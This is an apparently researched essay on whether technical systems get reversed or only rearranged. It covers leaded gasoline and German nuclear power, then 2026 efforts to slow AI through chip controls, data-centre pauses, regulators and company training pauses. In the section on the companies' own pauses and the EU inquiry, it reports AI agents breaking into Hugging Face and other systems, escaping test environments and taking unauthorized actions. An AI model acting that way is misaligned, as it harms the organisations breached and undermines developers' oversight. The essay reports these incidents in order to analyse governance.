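To tell whether a system was reversed or only rearranged, it helps to ask whether people lost the service, whether the equipment disappeared, whether the controlling organisation lost its position, and whether growth ended.

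| System | Service gone? | Equipment gone? | Controlling organisation gone? | Growth gone? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French optical telegraph | No, electric lines took over | Yes | No, the same administration stayed | Yes | Reversed |
| American streetcars | No, cars and buses took over | Almost all | Partly, many companies switched to buses | Yes, apart from a few short new lines | Reversed |
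| British coal-fired electricity | No, mainly gas and wind took over | Yes, every station closed | No, most power companies changed fuels | Yes | Reversed |
| Leaded gasoline for cars | No, unleaded took over | Partly, refiners converted their plants | Partly, additive makers lost their market | Yes | Reversed |
| German nuclear power | No, other sources took over | Closed, with demolition under way | No, but the utilities left the business | Yes | Reversed so far |
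| US nuclear power | No | Mostly no | No | Orders stopped, but output grew for decades | Stalled |
| Bell System | No | No | Yes, though its successors merged | No | Rearranged |
| US electricity monopoly | No | No | Only over power stations, in some states | No | Rearranged |
| IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta | No | No | No | No | Not broken up |

People kept the service in every case. If a reversal required them to lose it, none of these systems would count as reversed, and the sceptics would be right by definition. The other three questions are more informative because their answers differ from case to case.

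The five reversals show that complete decline happens, but not how often, because they are not a random sample. The cases Sovacool and colleagues rely on when they write "rarely" have the same limitation.

### Germany's nuclear exit

German nuclear power is the hardest of these cases for the sceptics, because the government closed working reactors that no cheaper rival had driven out of the market. The industry had stopped growing long before the closures, though. Germany's last new reactor opened in 1989.

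The Chernobyl accident in 1986 made many Germans reconsider nuclear power. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase it out. The agreement gave each reactor a quota of electricity equivalent to about 32 years of operation. Berliner Zeitung's *Atomkraft?* dates the exit to 2002, when the agreement became law. In 2010 a coalition of conservatives and liberals under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. At that point, the sceptics could have cited Germany as a failed phase-out.

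The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 changed Merkel's mind. Germany was then getting about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. A law that took effect in August ended the operation of eight reactors immediately and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. Because Russia had cut gas supplies, the government later let the last three reactors run a few months past the deadline, until 15 April 2023.

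Demolition has continued since then. The German parliament's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026) confirms that all three plants received dismantling permits between April 2023 and September 2024. Isar 2 in Bavaria received its second and last permit on 7 October 2026, according to *Abrissgenehmigung für Isar 2* (2026), a polemic against the demolition. The permit covers the steel vessel that held the reactor core, and the owner plans to finish clearing the site in 2040.

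Germany ended nuclear power generation but rearranged its electricity system as a whole. The same grid delivers power to the same customers, and renewable sources grew from about 17 per cent of consumption in 2010 to more than half in 2023. German factories in Gronau and Lingen still enrich uranium and make fuel for foreign reactors.

### The argument over a restart

Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's exit from nuclear power a "serious strategic mistake" in January 2026, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*. In March, after the president of the European Commission criticised countries that had given up nuclear power, he said he regretted the decision but could not reverse it. ERR's *Merz* explains that his Social Democratic partners oppose a return, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with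 which he refuses to cooperate. On 9 July all the other parties in parliament voted down an AfD motion to return to nuclear power, according to the Bundestag's *Reform des Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetzes* (2026).

Former plant managers argued in June that Germany's recently closed reactors could run again. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they relied on a study that the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia helped prepare. According to the study, companies could modernise up to 14 reactors without subsidy. But the managers conceded that the present operators have no interest in a restart under current rules, and they blamed nuclear law for keeping other investors away.

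Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein* reports that a study by the bank LBBW put the cost of reactivating six reactors at €21 billion to €42 billion, with a central estimate of €30 billion. If each reactor has a capacity of 1.35 gigawatts and produces 90 per cent of its maximum output, the six would generate about 64 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. Repaying €30 billion over 20 years at 6 per cent interest would then add about €41 to the cost of each MWh, before fuel, wages and waste. The added cost would be €29 at the lowest estimate and €57 at the highest.

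Those figures don't rule out a restart, but an investor would need German government policy to stay the same for decades, and it changed direction in 2000, 2010 and 2011.

Keeping the last three reactors open would have been much cheaper. The economic research institute IWH estimated in 2024 that this would have lowered wholesale electricity prices by 1 to 8 per cent between mid-April and December 2023. It judged the effect small and did not subtract the cost of running the plants. Patrick Graichen, a senior official in the economics ministry at the time of the closures, acknowledged in November 2026 that the reactors would have supplied relatively cheap power, but he still defended closing them because of the risk of accidents.

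### What makes a reversal permanent?

A law is usually the easiest obstacle to remove. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift its ban on new plants (*Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot nach Marathondebatte auf*, 2026). In Spain, parties that favour nuclear power won an election in late November 2026, and Heatmap News expects them to abandon the plan to close the country's reactors (*Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*, 2026). All three countries still had working reactors when their politicians changed course. Germany has none, so amending its Atomic Energy Act would only let companies apply for new licences.

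Lost skills take longer to replace. Koretsky cites a study of nuclear power in Eastern Europe, where specialists left for better-paid work after the Soviet collapse and the plants they had run broke down more often. The German managers reply that reactors of German design, or similar ones, are running in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Brazil. The knowledge therefore survives, but a restarted German plant would have to hire or train enough skilled staff.

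Demolition does more lasting damage. The nuclear advocate Rainer Klute says that Germany can still repair what it has dismantled, and the Nuklearia study puts the deadline for doing so several years away. Both are probably right about pumps and pipes, but the pressure vessel is harder to replace. It is radioactive, so workers have to cut it up by remote control, and few factories can make a new one. Once the vessels are gone, a restart would be more like building a new plant.

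Losing a site can be just as final, as American cities found when they wanted their old streetcar routes back. German nuclear sites still have strong grid connections, which make them attractive for other projects. The owner of Brokdorf, for example, plans to install a large battery there.

Replacements also make a return less likely. The German parliament approved auctions for about 20 new power stations, totalling 9 gigawatts, on the day it rejected the AfD's motion. The stations must stay available for 15 years, and most will probably burn gas at first. Their owners will have reason to oppose anything that reduces demand for the stations, much as the owners of nuclear plants once did.

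Germany's reversal is therefore well advanced but not yet permanent. The country's nuclear waste will last much longer than its reactors. In November 2026 the Greens were still asking the government for a plan to store the waste until a permanent site is ready, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Konzept für Atommüllzwischenlagerung* (2026).

### How the level decides the verdict

Any ending looks like a rearrangement if we define the system widely enough. Leaded gasoline shows this most clearly.

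| Level | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lead additive in road fuel | Every country stopped using it | Reversed |
| Gasoline | Refiners changed the recipe and kept their customers | Rearranged |
| The automobile | Americans more than doubled the distance they drove between 1970 and 1996 | Kept growing |

If we choose the level at which to define a system after seeing what happened to it, no evidence can count against either the claim that systems never end or the claim that they do. Someone who believes systems never end can answer every counterexample by moving up a level. They can say that gasoline survived the loss of the additive, and that the car will survive on electricity if gasoline disappears. A company's withdrawal of one model of car could likewise be used to show that systems do end, though hardly anyone would call that the reversal of a large technical system.

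The level should therefore be chosen in advance to suit the purpose of the question. A doctor concerned about lead in children's blood should look at the additive, and at that level the phase-out succeeded. A planner who wants fewer cars in a city should look at road transport, where the same phase-out changed almost nothing and may even have helped the car by making it less harmful. The answer also depends on the date, as cloud seeding shows.

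*From terminating to transforming* warns governments about the same problem. Bans on the pesticide DDT led to new rules for approving chemicals, but overall pesticide production and use then grew significantly. Japan plans to phase out conventional cars by 2035, but it has invested heavily in hydrogen, much of it made from high-carbon fuels such as Australian lignite. A ban on combustion engines would also leave traffic and road space largely unchanged.

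The warning matters most when the larger system causes the harm. Lead itself was poisonous, so removing it from gasoline solved most of the problem even though people kept driving. Britain's coal phase-out is a less complete success because its main purpose was to cut carbon emissions, and the gas-fired stations that replaced much of the coal still emit roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal per unit of electricity.

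## What has slowed or redirected AI development so far?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a large technical system of chip factories, data centres, power supplies, laboratories and paying customers. In 2025 and 2026, governments and AI companies used measures such as rules, lawsuits and refusals to build, which held up particular exports, permits and training runs, mostly for weeks or months. But spending, revenue and the measured ability of the best models kept rising.

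### Controls on advanced chips

Developers train their largest models on specialised processors, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. In 2022 the US government began to restrict exports of the most advanced ones to China. It later relaxed the controls, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Department of Commerce began to review such exports case by case rather than refusing them by default. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. The H200 was also two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

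The change reopened less of the Chinese market than Nvidia had hoped, because the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic processors and restricted imports of the H200. In November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume.

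A day earlier the US government had tightened a different part of the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that an interim rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the rule will redirect chips to other customers without reducing Nvidia's total sales.

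The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But the Indian Express also describes a study of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of leading Chinese models. The study found patterns suggesting that developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. US officials' support for the controls has also varied. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the export-control agency had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

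### Limits on data centres

The largest American attempt to hold back data centres took place in Texas. By August 2026 companies had asked ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to connect projects that would draw an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. Approvals would stop until the audit was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres (The National Law Review, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*).

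Texas's halt to data centre permits lasted eight weeks. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners caught the state agency clearing some construction permits despite the order. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system so that staff would have to review each application on paper. It returned to normal reviews on 16 November. One of the first permits after that went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

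Abbott had separately paused grid connections until the audit was finished. ERCOT planned to deliver its findings on 10 December, more than four months after the order. On 3 November, Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised her own moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

Neither halt stopped builders who already had approval. Kern (2026) notes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the software company Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus by September. Some companies also avoid the grid by arranging their own power supply. Chevron, for example, plans to generate power for a Microsoft site.

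The size of the queue makes the pause look more important than it was. The queue's 474 gigawatts are more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and the chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that many of the projects would never come. The queue could therefore shrink by hundreds of gigawatts without losing any projects that would have been built.

Local governments have also acted. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to a headline that accompanies DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The county has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. A county can keep a data centre out, but the developer may build elsewhere.

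### Regulators and lawsuits

The European Union has the strongest formal power over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual sales of $60 billion, 3 per cent would be $1.8 billion.

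So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some requests concerned safety and security, while others asked more than 30 companies about their training material. On 6 November it sent further questions to two American companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, asking how often their systems had escaped from tests and which of these incidents had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

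A request for information doesn't stop a company from training or selling a model. The extent of the Commission's powers is also unclear. Some lawyers think the law covers only models that are already on the market, and most of the incidents involved models that were still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the law applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies could challenge that interpretation in court.

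The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and began investigating before the worst incidents became public. Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* reports that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation when the investigation became public. In October the FTC issued subpoenas for documents on security failures and safeguards.

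There is little evidence yet that liability has slowed AI companies down. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. The FTC's chairman has suggested that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause. But none of the reports cited here attributes a pause to a damages claim or an insurer's refusal of cover. The antitrust order against Google bans exclusive contracts for its Gemini app, which limits how the company distributes AI but not what it can build.

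### The companies' own pauses

The clearest interruptions to AI training came from AI companies themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later admitted that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during security tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these disclosures by date.

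The pauses that followed affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks in August |
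| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in some higher-risk environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | From late September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended, from 28 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
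| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, the most advanced kind | Open-ended, announced on 30 November |

The August dates for OpenAI come from its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's summer pause was more surprising, because the company had said earlier that it wouldn't need one if it followed its safety rules, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

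OpenAI resumed frontier AI training in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred the models from the internet and had teams of agents look for ways out of their test environments, then fixed the flaws they found. In a pilot review, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

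Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining and that he would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Alignment means making a model act in line with people's intentions and values. Amodei also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

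Outsiders have no good way to check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. The prospectus also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

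Anthropic's sales did not stop either. It released one new model in September and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei has said that the company kept an earlier model, Mythos, from general release between February and June and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If so, that decision set the company back more than the six-week delay did, though it attracted less attention.

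### Attempts to agree on a slower pace

A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to those that don't. Several proposals in 2026 tried to address this problem. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Zvi) recounts the argument that followed about when a slowdown would be wise. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. It proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly regulate the pace, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

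Only the first of these has made much progress. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, where their companies signed an accord promising safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The accord is voluntary and does not limit training. Trump had written the week before that he would "only encourage AI", and he said that existing law enforcement could deal with any problems.

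In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation. He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a more capable successor without human involvement. Under his proposal, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

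Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days and can't start the next until the last one is available to help. A 14-day wait for each new model would stretch the cycle to 134 days, so the company would produce about 10 per cent fewer models a year. A 60-day wait would reduce the number by a third, and a 90-day wait by 43 per cent. These are upper limits, because the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. UNN reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests that losing that help temporarily would slow development somewhat.

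Amodei's critics disagree with him from opposite directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan gives regulators too much power and lets large companies shape rules that keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports his views, adds that Google had released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October. The site is partisan, but the point about competitors is fair.

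In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

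### Do the growth figures show any of this?

Orders for nuclear plants collapsed long before nuclear output fell, so planned investment is the first place to look for a slowdown in AI, and it shows no sign of one. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July.

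Revenue has grown even faster. Anthropic was taking in more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's sales passed $20 billion a year in 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reports more than three times that by late September. Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, so they are uncertain.

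The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 that Epoch has measured since September 2024.

These figures show no effect from any of the levers, but most of the figures are too early to show one. The companies announced their spending plans before the Texas order and the pauses in training. GPT-6 Astra came out two months before Anthropic was due to start pretraining its next model, and a model whose training begins in January will not be ready for months.

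Any effect of the pauses would also be small relative to the precision of the index. At 14 points a year, the index rises about half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six. Epoch has given the same model, OpenAI's o1, scores of 142.3 and 142.7 in different editions of its table, so revisions can be nearly as large as the effect of a two-week pause. The index also tracks the best model from any company, so if Anthropic stops for six weeks and Google does not, the highest score may still rise on schedule.

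Fast growth can also hide the effect of restrictions. If the four companies' spending would have risen by 90 per cent without restrictions, rather than 77 per cent, the restrictions have cut it by about $54 billion, yet the growth would still look like an uninterrupted boom. Spending also rises when chips, buildings and grid connections become more expensive, in which case the increase overstates how much computing power the companies have added.

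The stock market gives a more recent but less reliable signal. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, more than any company before it. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved.

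## Would the levers that worked on older systems work on AI?

The restrictions and pauses of 2026 were too small and too recent to show what a determined effort could do. Researchers had already argued for years about whether people can hold back a technology as valuable as AI. Much of their disagreement is about which older technologies AI resembles.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

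Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, citing human cloning, geoengineering and medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Minor obstacles can also delay inventions that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

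Her colleague Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from three cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). One is geoengineering. Cooling the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most research. A few people can have a large effect at this stage. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers about it grew more than 20-fold in two years. Korzekwa's main doubt about his cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits, so the incentive to pursue these technologies may have been weaker than the totals suggest.

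Nuclear power is a weaker example of restraint than Grace and Korzekwa suppose, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors largely due to weak demand and expensive capital.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected more cases. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. He thinks we undercount such decisions because unbuilt technologies leave few records, and because people assume afterwards that the technologies would never have worked. His list had grown to about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study. He says early electric cars, one of his examples, failed partly because buyers found gasoline cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation.

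Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. People found it easier to abandon technologies that had no profitable uses during development, that belonged to a single institution or that the public disliked. AI has many developers and already earns money. Most of his cases also ended at the design or laboratory stage, before many users depended on them.

### Why competition may defeat restraint

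Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who became head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has argued since his doctoral work that military and economic competition limits a society's freedom to refuse a technology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he accepted the saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that competition "forces us through". In his view, a society can ignore a useful technology only until a rival uses it to take that society's resources or territory.

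Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers tightly restricted firearms from the seventeenth century. He says the Japanese forgot how to make them, but historians dispute this. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and demonstrated its cannon. Within about 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successor set out to industrialise. Dafoe also notes that Britain replaced its local electricity systems with a national grid because the local systems cost too much.

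These examples show that restraint can fail, but can also last for decades or centuries if rivals are far away. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly but only after a delay, partly by making the whole economy more productive. If AI follows this pattern, a country that slows down for a year or two may lose less than talk of a race implies. Some uses, such as breaking into computers, could matter sooner.

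Grace uses a simple game to question whether AI is a race. Two players each have 10 units of wealth and can spend 1 unit to build a powerful AI. If only one builds it, that player takes everything the other has. But there is a 50 per cent chance that any attempt to build destroys both players' wealth. The table shows the average result for the first player.

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
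| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player refrains | −10 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45 per cent. If the rival is already building, joining in is better than holding back until p reaches 90 per cent. Both players should therefore race when p is below 45 per cent, and neither should when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each player does best by copying the other, so a reliable way to check that the other side has stopped would help.

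Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. If the disaster caused a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45 to about 8 per cent. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, so people who accept the game could still disagree about whether to race.

Belief in a race can also help create one. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a warning from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that when influential people think technology drives history, their belief has "real consequences". For example, an official who thinks restraint is hopeless won't prepare the inspections that would make it possible.

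### Will institutions still respond to people?

Every lever in the older cases depended on institutions that needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers or voters. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that this need helps keep institutions serving human interests. If AI does more of the work, companies and governments can depend less on people, who gradually lose influence even if no AI system turns against them. Strikes put less pressure on employers who don't need the strikers, and a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to restrain them.

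Automation can also weaken the industry that automates. In British coal, machines replaced most of the miners, which left fewer voters to defend the industry. Data centres employ few people once they are built, so they may be politically weak for the same reason. But the miners lost their jobs in an economy that still needed other workers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose bargaining power across the whole economy. No earlier technology has replaced human labour that broadly, so we can't confirm their forecast from history. If they are right, the levers will be harder to use later.

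### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting those products adopted, and warns of a large gap between models and products. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades because institutions and regulations slow it.

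On this view, product rules and liability should work on AI much as they worked on earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and think drastic restrictions could make matters worse. A review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, points out that their position is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

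In one reply, *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035. She also opposes slowing down, because adversaries would keep developing offensive uses.

Slow adoption helps anyone who wants to regulate how hospitals or banks use AI, but it offers less protection against misuse that needs only one capable model and one determined user.

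### Comparing AI with the older systems

In a comment on Grace's essay, the policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that "slowing down AI" covers very different measures, from cutting investment in computing to restraint in releasing models. The most important distinction is between training new models and using those already released. A company can release a model by keeping it on its own computers and selling access, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can run a copy.

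| Property | Older systems | Training new AI models | Using released AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable component | Lead was a separate additive | No dangerous ingredient to leave out | Companies can block some uses of models they host |
| Concentrated supply | One company made the last lead additive | A few companies make the best chips | Many people own chips that can run a model |
| Affordable substitute | Unleaded gasoline, buses, gas-fired power | Existing models | Human labour or older software |
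| Attributable harm | Blood tests tracked lead | Test records, if companies disclose them | Clear for a break-in, unclear for lost jobs |
| Outside finance | Utilities borrowed for years before earning anything | Important for independent developers | Less important, because customers pay for use |
| Rivalry between states | Little at stake | Strong | Strong for military and cyber uses |
| Ease of copying | Nobody could copy a telephone network | Methods spread easily, large data centres don't | Published weights cost almost nothing to copy |

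A rule on one component worked for gasoline because refiners could leave out the lead and sell almost the same fuel. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon. It is hard to ban only the dangerous part of such a general technology, because the skill that helps a model repair software also helps it attack software. Component rules therefore work poorly on training. They work better on hosted models, because a regulator can limit which outside systems an AI agent may reach, much as the FCC set conditions for what customers could attach to the telephone network.

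Concentrated supply strengthens export controls and makes it easier to track who is training large models. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. But a sole supplier also has the most to lose if sales fall. Innospec, for example, bribed officials to keep buying its lead fuel additive. Chip controls also do little to restrict a model that people can already run on chips they own.

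If training halted, users could keep their current models as a substitute for new ones, at no extra cost. Withdrawing released models would be harder, and would become more so each year as companies dismiss staff or redesign their work. Resistance to a halt in training would come mainly from developers and governments that want to be ahead of their rivals, because an older model is a poor substitute for that purpose.

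Visible harm helps lawsuits, liability claims and political campaigns. Korzekwa finds that opponents of nuclear power and human challenge trials still cite accidents and scandals from decades ago. Companies' records may allow investigators to trace a particular break-in, but showing that someone lost a job because of AI is much harder. Korzekwa also points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a lever that works only after an accident would come too late.

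Refusing finance could slow training, especially by developers that don't yet earn enough to pay for their own expansion. Google or Microsoft could continue for longer using profits from other businesses. Delay is also costly because chips lose value while they sit idle, which is a different reason than for nuclear plants. If a company buys $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years, and a permit dispute leaves them idle for one, it loses about $2 billion of their value, before interest. AI funding has collapsed before, along with interest in the field, during the "AI winters". AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these as possible cases, but AI Impacts hasn't investigated them.

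Rivalry between states makes governments more willing to impose export controls and less willing to limit their own developers. Streetcars didn't raise this problem, because no government feared that a rival would gain a military advantage by keeping them. Grace argues that countries often converge on caution without a treaty, and gives the genetic modification of humans as an example. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But many governments see AI as a source of power, and few saw edited babies that way.

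The biggest difference between hosted and published models is that anyone can copy a published one. A company can switch off a hosted model in a day, far quicker than any of the older phase-outs. Nobody can recall published weights, so the remaining levers are rules on what people do with them. Training needs large, visible facilities, which makes inspection easier, but Korzekwa warns that it may be hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Limits on sales wouldn't stop training, because a developer could keep using its best models internally.

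### How much can change during a lawsuit?

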